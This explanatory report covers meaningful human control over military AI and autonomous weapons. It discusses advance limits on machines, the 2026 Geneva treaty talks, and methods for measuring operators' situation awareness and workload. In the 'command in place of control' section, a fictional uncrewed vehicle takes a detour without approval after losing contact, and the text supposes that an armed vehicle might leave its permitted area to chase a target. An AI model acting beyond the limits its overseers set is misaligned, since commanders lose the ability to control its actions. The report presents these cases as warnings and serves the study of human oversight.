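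A programmer can easily end up making a moral decision by default. If the design requires the software to mark "hostile vehicles" but does not specify how sure it must be, whoever sets the confidence threshold decides how much risk innocent drivers will bear. Heijnen and colleagues want developers to have a way to send such questions back to the design team. They also point out that forces often neglect the period between development and use, when someone has to adapt the system to a particular mission, and that methods for doing this are lacking.

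They list 15 methods of control as examples, with the delay between applying each one and its effect on the system's behaviour. The delay is more than a day for 11 of them, including choosing training data, restricting where a system may be used and fencing off the area where it works. Two methods take between ten seconds and a day. Only two, taking over the machine remotely and adjusting its level of automation, take effect in less than ten seconds. The list suggests that few of the methods available to designers depend on an operator intervening at the last second, though it is not a survey of practice.

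*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes an earlier version of the loop, in which the main decisions are made by a team that includes lawyers, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations. The team assesses the risks, defines the goals and values, and checks periodically whether people still have meaningful control. No institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. Some participants may also lack the time or money to take part, or fear that the project will use their presence to gain approval. TNO's invented scenarios clarify how the loop works, but they are not evidence that it gives people more control.

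### How advance limits work

Elands and colleagues describe a mission in which supervision breaks down halfway through. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades are approaching a UN compound, and refugees are walking towards it from a nearby village. The commander uses live pictures from her own drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above the refugees, but then she loses the pictures.

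She could keep firing blind, stop firing, or switch the defence system to fully automatic. Stopping would endanger the first refugees to reach the compound, since they cannot find shelter immediately. The automatic system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but it still receives data from her drone and is designed not to attack drones above people. She chooses the automatic mode, which is reasonable only because somebody foresaw the problem during design and built in that limit.

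In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, sorts the ways of setting such limits into three groups. Hardware sets the firmest limits. A machine with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Operational constraints restrict where and when the machine may be used. Targeting parameters specify what it may attack and what evidence it needs to do so.

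Wood's main example is a weapon that identifies tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They could also require a match from a camera, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles it must never attack. Each limit compensates for a known weakness, so the method works only if testers have found the weaknesses and told the users about them.

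The area from which an unexpected vehicle could reach the target grows roughly with the square of the time limit. Suppose planners know of every vehicle near the target at launch, and new ones can approach at 40 kilometres an hour. In a quarter of an hour, a vehicle could arrive from 10 kilometres away. In two hours, it could arrive from 80 kilometres away, which makes the area 64 times larger. Roads and checkpoints would change these figures, but halving the time limit would still cut the area to roughly a quarter.

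Navies have relied on advance limits for decades. The Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns, which date from the 1970s, defend ships against incoming missiles without using AI. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* explains that once a person activates them, they search for and fire at anything that matches set values for features such as speed and angle of approach. They also destroy friendly objects that match. Forces accept this because they use the guns as a last resort against objects, people supervise the guns and can disable them, and open water contains few bystanders. The same settings could be disastrous near a civilian airport, so designers need to judge the limits together with the place of use.

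### Whether advance limits count as control

Some campaigners insist on human control over each attack. Article 36 asked for this in 2013, when it introduced the term "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Wood quotes this passage to argue against it.

There is a good case for this position. An attacker has to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Someone who fires a guided missile at a particular tank can look at what is around it, whereas someone who launches a weapon like the Harpy has chosen only a category of target within an area. Schraagen takes this distinction from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who consider it the new element in autonomous weapons. The harm to people near a target is hard to weigh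 when nobody knows which target it will be or where. If the judgement was made two hours earlier, the scene may also have changed since then.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two requirements for meaningful human control. A system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to trace its actions to someone who understands the moral significance of those actions. They expected autonomous weapons to fail the first requirement because these weapons cannot adjust to everything that matters morally around them.

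Wood objects that requiring human control over each attack would prohibit missile defences already in use, since people are too slow to approve every shot. It might even prohibit shells that scatter many warheads. It is also unclear what counts as one attack, because in international law an "attack" can be a large operation with many strikes. Campaigners could answer the missile-defence objection by exempting weapons that fire only at missiles. A bigger problem is that a person might approve every strike and still have only nominal control, like the operator with eleven proposals in the queue.

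#### Carrying out the user's will

Wood himself argues that a system out of contact can still carry out its user's will. All weapons leave human control at some point. Nobody can recall a bullet, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot choose where the fragments go. What matters is that a competent person understood the weapon, chose the time and place, and could reasonably foresee the results. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the machine applies them, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop.

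He calls such weapons "will-extending" and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, whose users let the machine decide for them. His main example of offloading is the decision-support system, because people may defer to its advice even though they make the final choice. The user of an unsupervised weapon, by contrast, has to think through the whole engagement beforehand.

His argument assumes that states act in good faith and excludes weapons that learn during the mission, and he wants narrow limits on area and time. But he also holds that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. That is control over a tool, whereas the NATO group's description concerns influence over effects, and the shooter has very little influence over where the bullets land.

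If the drone in the funeral procession case had been armed, Wood could say that its user kept control and took a risk that turned out badly. Van Diggelen and colleagues would treat the same case as a possible loss of control.

Wood's version makes it harder for a commander to escape blame by saying that the machine was out of control. But under it, almost any weapon in competent hands counts as controlled, so the term rules out few bad deployments and other rules have to prevent the rest.

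#### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong model for armed forces. Many Western forces practise mission command, in which leaders explain a mission's purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Constant supervision of a machine needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it removes the speed that made autonomy attractive. Under their approach, a commander who delegates to a machine within certified bounds would remain responsible for its actions, as for those of human subordinates.

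A fictional evacuation illustrates this. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander gives spoken orders to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one that debris might block, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander picks the partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time.

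Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without permission. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

A good human driver would probably have done the same. If the journey was meant to take an hour, the limit allowed three minutes and the detour took just over four, but waiting for a connection could have killed the soldier. Rigid limits can therefore defeat the purpose people set them for.

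The example also shows the danger of flexible limits. The vehicle had already started the detour when the commander approved it. Its fail-safe mode gives it more freedom when communications fail, so its designers had presumably decided in advance that it could start without approval. An armed vehicle that followed the same logic might leave its permitted area to pursue a target because this seemed to serve the mission. A safer design would let the commander specify which limits the machine may relax when it loses contact and which it must never cross.

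Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023, proposed directives for machines that come closer to that. According to Hepworth and colleagues, she modelled them on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust. Their vignette is a thought experiment about a vehicle that does not exist.

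#### Judgments spread over the lifecycle

Another view is that control is a series of human judgments rather than a single act. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these judgments among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and the interface. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and under what constraints. Operators guide and observe the weapon and end an engagement that is going wrong, but in some ways they have the least control.

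On this view, advance limits are an ordinary part of control, and a commander's constraints may matter more than a last-minute intervention. This view fits how forces make decisions and draws attention to errors that an operator could never correct, such as biased training data. But everyone may assume that somebody else exercised the judgment that mattered, so Just Security recommends that states specify who makes each judgment, when and how. Even then, earlier decisions cannot make up for a missing one, such as a judgment about who might be near the target at the time of the attack.

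These positions differ less over a ship's gun in open water than over a weapon searching a town. Advance limits can meet the NATO group's description of control when the people who set them can predict the situation well enough to prevent unwanted effects. How well they can predict it depends on the place, the duration and the machine, so judging each use requires evidence about that use. A general rule for or against advance limits would get some cases wrong.

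### The UN talks at the end of 2026

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the weapons convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, describes an all-night session that ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. States instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations.

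Most states had wanted more, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while the Guardian put the number above 100. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors could block it. The Guardian stresses Russia's objections, while Jurist blames both Russia and the United States. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

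The drafts leave considerable room for advance limits. A 2025 version that Wood quotes calls for a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it, which people could try to ensure before launch. The December 2025 draft includes some advance limits itself. Diplomats reportedly struck out a human review requirement in September that was much closer to control over each attack. States that want it restored have until 2028 to persuade the others.

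## Measuring situation awareness: simulations paused for questions

Setting limits before a mission requires foresight about what the machine will encounter, but a supervisor has to understand what it is doing now. Testers can check that understanding by stopping a simulation without warning and asking the supervisor questions. One requirement for the imaginary airfield system was that operators answer 90% of such questions about an approaching object correctly. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed the best-known version of the method in the late 1980s, along with the model of situation awareness behind it.

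### The three levels

Endsley's model divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection, which specialists call levels 1, 2 and 3. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) describe it as arguably the most frequently used model. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and wanted to give military testers a common definition because they disagree about what situation awareness covers.

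At level 1, the airfield operator notices an object two kilometres away flying at 30 metres a second. At level 2, the operator understands that the object is heading for the fuel store and that no friendly flight is due. At level 3, the operator predicts that it will arrive in a little over a minute.

The situation also includes the software, and an operator can follow the object perfectly without knowing what the software is doing. An operator who is aware of the software might notice that the camera feed has gone (level 1), realise that the "hostile" label now depends on radar alone (level 2), and expect the software to launch an interceptor in 40 seconds, perhaps at a flock of geese (level 3).

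Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, describe a possible example from aviation. An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, and the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew where they wanted the aircraft to go but didn't know what they had told the automation to do.

Experienced operators reach all three levels faster because they know where to look. But Green and colleagues warn that experts can also overlook information that contradicts their expectations. At the airfield, an experienced operator may assume that any drone that appears on a Tuesday is the farmer's crop sprayer.

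### From goals to questions

Testers first have to work out what someone needs to know to do the job, using goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview people who know the work about their goals, the decisions these involve and the information each decision requires. The analysts arrange the answers in a hierarchy, sort the information by level of situation awareness and turn each item into a question.

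Suppose the airfield operator's goal is to protect the base without shooting down harmless aircraft. One decision under this goal is whether to forbid a launch. It could lead to these questions:

| Level | Subject | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object | Where is it? Mark the place on a blank map. | Simulator's records |
| 1 | Software | Which sensors is it using? | Software's log |
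| 2 | Object | Which part of the base is it heading for, if any? | Simulator's records |
| 2 | Software | Is the evidence for its label stronger or weaker than at the last alert? | Expert with full information |
| 3 | Object | Where will it be in 30 seconds? | Simulator, run forward from the pause |
| 3 | Software | What will it do next if you do nothing, and when? | Simulator, run forward from the pause |

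The analysis is slow, but it can expose a fault before anyone runs a trial. If operators need to know which sensors the software is using and no screen shows this, the designers have a problem that training won't solve. Analysts can easily leave out questions about the software, because people interviewed about their present work may say little about a machine they have never used. Without those questions, operators could score highly in a trial while having no idea what the AI is doing.

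### How a pause works

Endsley called her method the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. She set out its rules in a paper for a conference volume, Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995).

Participants first practise, usually with three to five pauses, and then work through a simulated mission as they normally would. At a random moment the simulation stops and every screen goes blank. Everyone answers questions at the same time, without talking. They should guess when they are unsure, because people also rely on reasonable assumptions in real decisions. The mission resumes after a fixed period, such as two minutes, even if some questions remain unanswered.

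Testers then compare the answers with the simulator's records. They usually mark each answer right or wrong, allowing some tolerance. For example, an answer about an aircraft's speed might count as right if it is within ten miles per hour of the recorded speed. A question that a participant saw but did not answer counts as wrong.

Several of the rules stop participants from preparing for the questions. Endsley found that people work out the pattern if pauses always come at the same time or after the same event. She also advises testers to draw questions at random from the whole list, even if they care about only one subject. Otherwise participants will watch whatever they expect to be asked about, and a display might seem to improve awareness of altitude when it has only shifted attention from something else. Her informal rule is to allow three to five minutes before the first pause, so that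 people can build a picture of the situation, and at least a minute between pauses.

### Avionics, automation and the operator's understanding

In 1988 Endsley used questions of this kind to compare new fighter avionics with an older set. According to Green and colleagues, the test showed that the upgraded targeting system made pilots better at finding enemy aircraft. Counting simulated victories might have missed the improvement, because a pilot who knows where the enemy is can still lose through poor tactics or bad luck.

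An experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995 is more relevant to AI. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The researchers varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People who had been out of the loop took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Green and colleagues report that the loss was at level 2, meaning that people understood less under full automation than under partial automation or none.

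Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a machine solve a problem do not work through it themselves, so they may see the same symbols as before without understanding what the symbols mean together. A test limited to questions about positions and speeds could miss this.

Automation can also increase awareness. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a simulated control task and varied how four functions were divided between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Awareness was higher when the computer selected the option. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

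This result is awkward for weapons designers because selection, the function that Endsley and Kaber could automate with some benefit to awareness, is the one most advocates of human control want people to keep. Their laboratory task involved no moral decisions, so it gives no reason to let machines choose targets. The result does suggest that designers should measure how each division of work between people and machines affects awareness, because more human work did not always mean more awareness in this task.

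### Scoring 60 answers

Suppose testers compare an old and a new display for the airfield system. Six operators answer ten questions apiece with each display. They get 48 of 60 right (80%) with the new display and 36 of 60 (60%) with the old one.

A gap of 20 points looks large, but it could be partly luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary if the testers repeated the trial. If every answer were independent of the others, it would be:

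√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 points

The gap is nearly two and a half times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 36 points, so a buyer might conclude that the new display is probably better.

But the answers are not independent, because they come from only six people. An operator who misunderstands the software may get several questions wrong for the same reason. If the operator happened to look away just before a pause, every answer in that pause may suffer. The testers should therefore calculate how much each operator improved and see how much the improvements differ. Here are two invented results that both add up to 12 extra correct answers:

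| Extra correct answers with the new display | A | B | C | D | E | F | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| Two people improve | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 points |

If everyone improves by a similar amount, the evidence is much stronger than the first calculation indicated, because each operator serves as their own comparison. If only two people improve, the 95% interval includes zero and the trial has not shown that the display helps operators in general. The figure of 8 points is wrong in both cases. In the second case, asking the same six people more questions would do little to show whether the display helps operators in general, but recruiting more operators would help. The testers should also find out why four people gained nothing.

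Endsley advises collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for every design. Very few people could supply all of those answers, so a programme could follow this advice and still learn little about everyone else who will use the system.

#### Correct answers and false alarms

The percentage of correct answers can also mislead when most of the correct answers are the same. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, whose paper appears in Garland and Endsley's volume, dealt with this in a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. They asked operators whether a reading, such as a water level, had changed, was normal or would change. They then calculated a sensitivity score from how often operators reported real changes and how often they reported changes that had not happened. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator who always answers "no change" scores 0.5, even if that answer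 is usually right.

The researchers tried the method on six research staff at a simulator in Norway. At times they stopped one of two alarm displays, a text list, from updating. Among the three people who knew the plant best, the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when the list started updating again. The researchers had not expected this and suggested that the live list may have given these people too much detail. A result from three people is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test whether an extra screen of explanations from an AI system helps operators or distracts them.

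#### Comparing answers within a team

Testers can compare teammates' answers. Bolstad and Cuevas (2010), in *Integrating Situation Awareness Assessment Into Test and Evaluation*, distinguish team awareness (each member knows what they need to know for their own job) from shared awareness (members have the same understanding of what concerns them all). When two people answer the same question, both may be right, one may be wrong, both may be wrong in different ways, or both may give the same wrong answer.

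A shared error is probably the most dangerous for human control, because there is no disagreement that might prompt a check. Two people who have read the same mistaken label on the same screen will confirm each other's belief, so requiring a second person to approve a strike offers little protection in that case.

Bolstad and Cuevas also describe a simulated brigade exercise in which the organisers placed the deputy commander away from the commander to test a new formation. The exercise went well overall, but SAGAT questions showed that the deputy had not developed the same awareness as the commander, which would have mattered if he had needed to take over.

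### Other ways to measure awareness

Many trials cannot stop for questions, and testers often want something cheaper. Green and colleagues found that surveys make up most of the measurement in operational testing, the last trials before forces receive a system. The main alternatives to SAGAT are:

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | The mission continues with the screens on, and operators accept a question when they have a moment. Faster correct answers indicate better awareness. | Operators may put off questions when they are busiest |
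| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available and how well they understood. | It may mostly measure workload |
| Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) | Operators rate their own perception, comprehension and projection. | People cannot report what they do not know they missed |
| Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS) | An expert watches and rates behaviour that suggests awareness. | The expert cannot see what the operator is thinking |
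| Behaviour | Testers record reaction times, errors or eye movements. | The same action can follow from different beliefs |

Self-ratings are least reliable where control is most likely to be nominal. An operator who trusts a faulty AI system may feel well informed because the screen is clear and the system's output seems certain. The rating would then measure confidence. Bolstad and Cuevas note that this can be useful to know, and more so alongside objective questions. A mistaken operator who is unsure may ask for help, but a confident one will probably press "approve".

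SABARS does better than most surveys. Green and colleagues cite some evidence that its ratings agree with the results of objective questions and predict performance. But its designers wrote the items for platoon leaders fighting in towns. A tester who wants to rate drone operators has to start again with a new task analysis, and the new scale may not work as well.

Behaviour can reveal a loss of attention without pausing the simulation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, a 2014 paper, compared manual control of a simulated weapons task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone justifies leaving weapon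 release to the pilot.

That finding is useful to people who argue that human control and military effectiveness support each other. But a fast response shows only that the pilot was alert. The computer had already identified the target, and reaction times cannot show whether the pilot had any independent reason to believe the identification.

### Results from many studies

Endsley published two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, about a year apart. Green and colleagues cite the first, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020), for the finding that SART scores do not predict how well people answer objective questions. Operators who rate their awareness highly on SART may therefore know no more than those who rate it poorly.

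The second meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), reviewed 243 studies to compare ways of asking objective questions. It put sensitivity, the ability to detect differences in awareness, at 94% for SAGAT, 73% for questions that testers work into the conversation during a task, and 64% for SPAM. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

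The 94% is probably too high. Critics objected that Endsley's review selected and scored results by whether they were statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate effects. Researchers are also less likely to publish a trial in which a measure detected no effect. Endsley also invented SAGAT, so confirmation by other researchers is particularly valuable.

In 2022, Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues collected 678 associations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures. The average associations were medium-sized at best, and the team was less enthusiastic than Endsley about situation awareness as a whole. According to Green and colleagues, both this analysis and Endsley's found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance to a similar extent. The 2022 analysis also found that SART predicts performance only weakly, that SABARS does predict it, and that MARS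 does not.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and again found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that awareness accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance.

### Objections to the method

#### A pause may change what people do

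People who expect to be questioned may pay more attention than they would on an ordinary shift. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew the simulation would not pause. In the rest, they knew it might, and it stopped for two minutes in half of those.

The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. The enemy shot them down slightly more often when the pilots expected a pause that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pilots said the possibility of a pause had made no difference to them. In earlier experiments, as many as three pauses in a mission had not measurably affected performance either.

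Endsley's analysis treated the 90 missions as independent, although the same six pilots flew them all. The 8-point standard error above has the same problem. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect. Endsley suggests running half of the missions without pauses when testers also want to measure performance.

Testers also cannot freeze a real aircraft or a live battle to ask operators questions. Green and colleagues propose adding simulator sessions, or exercises lasting less than a day, to the main trial. These would show how well operators understand a simplified mission, which may be easier than the real one.

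#### Memory is not the same as awareness

When the screens go blank, operators have to answer from memory. A good operator may not memorise an object's altitude because looking it up takes half a second, and marking this person down would penalise the sensible habit of relying on the display.

Endsley replies that people remember what matters to their task. Her experiments found no sign that pilots' answers became less accurate during pauses of up to five or six minutes. This addresses the worry that people forget during the pause, but they may never have memorised something they could easily look up. SPAM handles that problem better, because the screens stay on and the time to answer shows how quickly people can find what they need. But operators choose when to answer, so SPAM may miss the hectic moments when they lose control.

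For the airfield operator, the better choice depends on the question. The operator has time to look up an altitude in the 40 seconds available, but should already know whether the software will fire by itself.

A pause can also make people seem more aware than they were. The question "Which part of the base is it heading for?" may prompt an operator to work out the answer for the first time. Short time limits on answers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

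#### Awareness predicts performance only loosely

If awareness accounts for so little of the variation in performance, a buyer might ask why anyone should pay to measure it. Endsley has always said that good awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them. This claim is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any positive association would fit.

A high interception rate at an airfield would reveal little about the operator's awareness, because the machine does most of the intercepting. That awareness would matter on the rare occasion when the machine was wrong, and it matters for responsibility in every engagement. To learn whether a person made an informed choice, a tester has to find out what the person knew.

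#### An abstraction cannot be measured

Charles Billings of Ohio State University made a more basic objection in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's volume. He argued that situation awareness is an abstraction in researchers' minds, and that nobody can measure an abstraction. Using it to explain accidents is also circular if investigators infer from a crew's error that the crew lost awareness, and then say that the loss of awareness caused the error.

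Billings did accept that researchers could measure what an operator knows about particular features of a situation. Testers can therefore avoid much of his objection by reporting answers to individual questions as well as an overall score. For example, they can report that four of six operators did not know that the camera had failed, a finding that doesn't depend on accepting the theory of situation awareness.

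He also drew a practical lesson from Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match reality completely. Attainable awareness is the best anyone could achieve with the information available, and actual awareness is what a particular operator has. If experts consistently know less than they could, the cause lies in training or in how the system presents its information. If even a perfect operator could not know enough, the designers have left out information the operator needs. An AI system that gives no indication of how it reached its label has this second problem, and blaming or retraining the operator would not fix it.

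Even with separate questions, testers have to choose a pass mark. With a 90% target, the wrong answers could be about trivial details or about the one fact that should have stopped the launch. Programmes could instead require every operator to answer a few critical questions correctly and set a lower target for the rest.

### AI teammates and decision aids

Most of the evidence comes from older automation. The 2026 meta-analysis includes studies only up to 2024, and many of the classic experiments used expert systems or simulated cockpits. Results from a 1995 expert system may not apply unchanged to software that can explain its recommendations in fluent English, sometimes wrongly. The evidence is also still scattered. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), published online in January, reviews earlier systematic reviews from several domains to help people choose between measures.

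Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at US Army organisations, treat awareness as a condition of human control over command systems in which AI rapidly generates many possible plans. They start from the premise that pressing a button in response to a computer, without awareness or "cognitive clarity", is not an acceptable level of human control. They also worry that commanders could have only nominal control over the output. Their paper describes imagined systems and does not test whether commanders would understand the plans.

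Testing this would require some changes to the usual method. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, advise the US Army to test pilots' decision aids in a range of realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones, and to use several complementary measures. Unusual cases matter because random pauses will seldom coincide with an AI system's mistakes. If the airfield software mislabels 2 alerts in 100, 60 pauses at randomly chosen alerts would catch about one mistake. Testers therefore have to plant more errors and pause at them, but also pause when the software is right, so that a pause does not signal an error.

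They also need a suitable score. If the question is whether the software's label is correct, an operator who always says yes will be right 98% of the time without ever catching a mistake. Counting detected errors and false alarms separately, as Collier and Follesø did with water levels, would reveal this.

Military routine already includes some checks on understanding. In a US Army confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. Madison and colleagues present both as ways for commanders to keep control of an operation. Green and colleagues suggest a similar check for trials, in which testers could compare the reports soldiers already send to headquarters with what was really happening, and score them for accuracy, completeness and speed. They stress that nobody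 has validated this method yet.

A commander could adapt the briefing for a machine that will operate out of contact. Before launch, the person who set the machine's limits would explain what it will do if it meets a funeral procession, loses a sensor or finds nothing to attack, and the testers would run the same cases in a simulator. This would measure the anticipatory awareness that van Diggelen's team at TNO identified as poorly understood. The commander could still change the limits or cancel the mission afterward.

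## Measuring workload: the NATO study of soldiers' cognitive load

An operator can understand a situation well and still have no attention to spare for checking what the software proposes. Questions about awareness may not reveal this, particularly if the pause to ask them comes in a quiet minute. Testers therefore also measure workload, which researchers who study soldiers usually call cognitive load. *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier*, a March 2025 report by Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues for the NATO research group HFM-319, reviews methods for measuring it in soldiers who fight on foot. The researchers expect the capacity to manage cognitive load to limit how well soldiers can operate on future battlefields.

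### Too much work and too little

Patton and Rubinstein (2023), in *A Proposed Methodology to Assess Cognitive Overload*, define overload as a decline in performance, which can happen to people who are not tired. Someone who receives two tasks at once usually has to put one on hold, as the airfield operator did when two alerts arrived together.

An overloaded operator may also keep up by doing less work on each alert. Comparing the radar track, the camera picture and the flight schedule takes much longer than reading the software's label and pressing a button. An operator who stops comparing them can answer every alert on time, and because the log will contain a decision for each one, no one could tell from it that control has become nominal.

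Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, distinguish tasks limited by a person's mental resources from tasks limited by the data, where more effort does not help. People can remember nine digits instead of four if they try harder, but trying harder does not sharpen a blurred letter on an eye chart. An operator with a poor picture of a truck has much the same problem. Extra staff or a rest break would do little to help, because the operator needs a better picture.

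*Studying cognitive load in defence* links the growing use of automation to "underload", or too little work, which goes with declining vigilance. Suppose the airfield software raises one alert an hour and mislabels 2 in 100. On average, the operator will see one mislabelled alert every 50 hours, or about one every six eight-hour shifts. By then, most people would be paying less attention to each alert than they did at the start.

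Cain notes in *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* that monitoring may count as low workload even though staying attentive is hard. Designers therefore cannot protect human control simply by giving the operator less to do.

### Four ways to measure it

Cain's 2007 review found that researchers had studied workload for 40 years without agreeing on a definition. Some define it as the number of things to do, some as time pressure, and others as what the person experiences. Nobody can observe workload directly, so testers infer it from four kinds of evidence.

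One way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. Ratings are cheap and need no equipment, but people usually give them after the task, when they may have forgotten a short peak in workload. Ratings of different things can also overlap, as SART's ratings of situation awareness do with ratings of workload.

Testers can also look at performance on the main task, but this may not show how much attention an operator has left. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, a study of the infantry squad leader's job, reports that people did worse on three of four tasks as demand rose. On the fourth, detecting events, they did equally well with 20, 40 or 80 events. They evidently had enough attention for all 80, but the scores don't show how much they had left. A buyer who wants to know how close an operator is to the limit needs some other measure.

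One way to measure workload is to add a second, very simple task. In the detection response task (DRT), a person presses a button whenever a light, sound or vibration occurs. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. Defence Research and Development Canada's *Future soldier technologies* (2020) describes a field version in which a device on the soldier's wrist vibrates every 18 to 30 seconds. The soldiers also wore heart-rate straps.

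At that pace a soldier gets about 150 signals an hour, which is enough to compare two pieces of equipment over a long exercise. But only one or two signals would normally fall within the airfield operator's 40-second window, so the DRT could not show whether the operator was overloaded during a particular alert. Testers would have to average over many similar alerts. They could also send signals more often, but the button presses might then become a burden themselves.

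The last group of measures is physiological. Testers can record heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, pupil size, blinks, eye movements, or electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain. These measures run continuously and do not require the operator to answer questions. However, heart activity and pupil size also respond to heat, fear, exercise and changes in light.

Cain lists criteria for choosing among the methods. A good measure responds reliably to changes in difficulty, indicates where the load comes from, detects brief peaks and does not interfere with the job. It should also be unaffected by things other than mental work, such as physical effort. No family of methods does well on every criterion, and a measure may suit a control room but not an infantry patrol.

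### Working out a NASA-TLX score

The best-known rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The operator then sees the six aspects in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six aspects make 15 pairs, and the number of times the operator picks an aspect becomes its weight. The formula is:

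weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Here are invented answers from an airfield operator after a busy shift:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 335 | 15 | 1,080 |

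The weighted score is 1,080 / 15 = 72. The plain average of the ratings is 335 / 6, or about 56. (The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a 40 means that the operator thought the shift had gone fairly well.)

The 16-point difference arises mainly because the operator works at a desk. The plain average includes the low rating for physical demand, which lowers the score even though the operator has too little time to think. The weighted average excludes that rating because this operator never picked physical demand as the larger source of workload. The same answers would meet a contract limit of 60 without the weights and exceed it with them.

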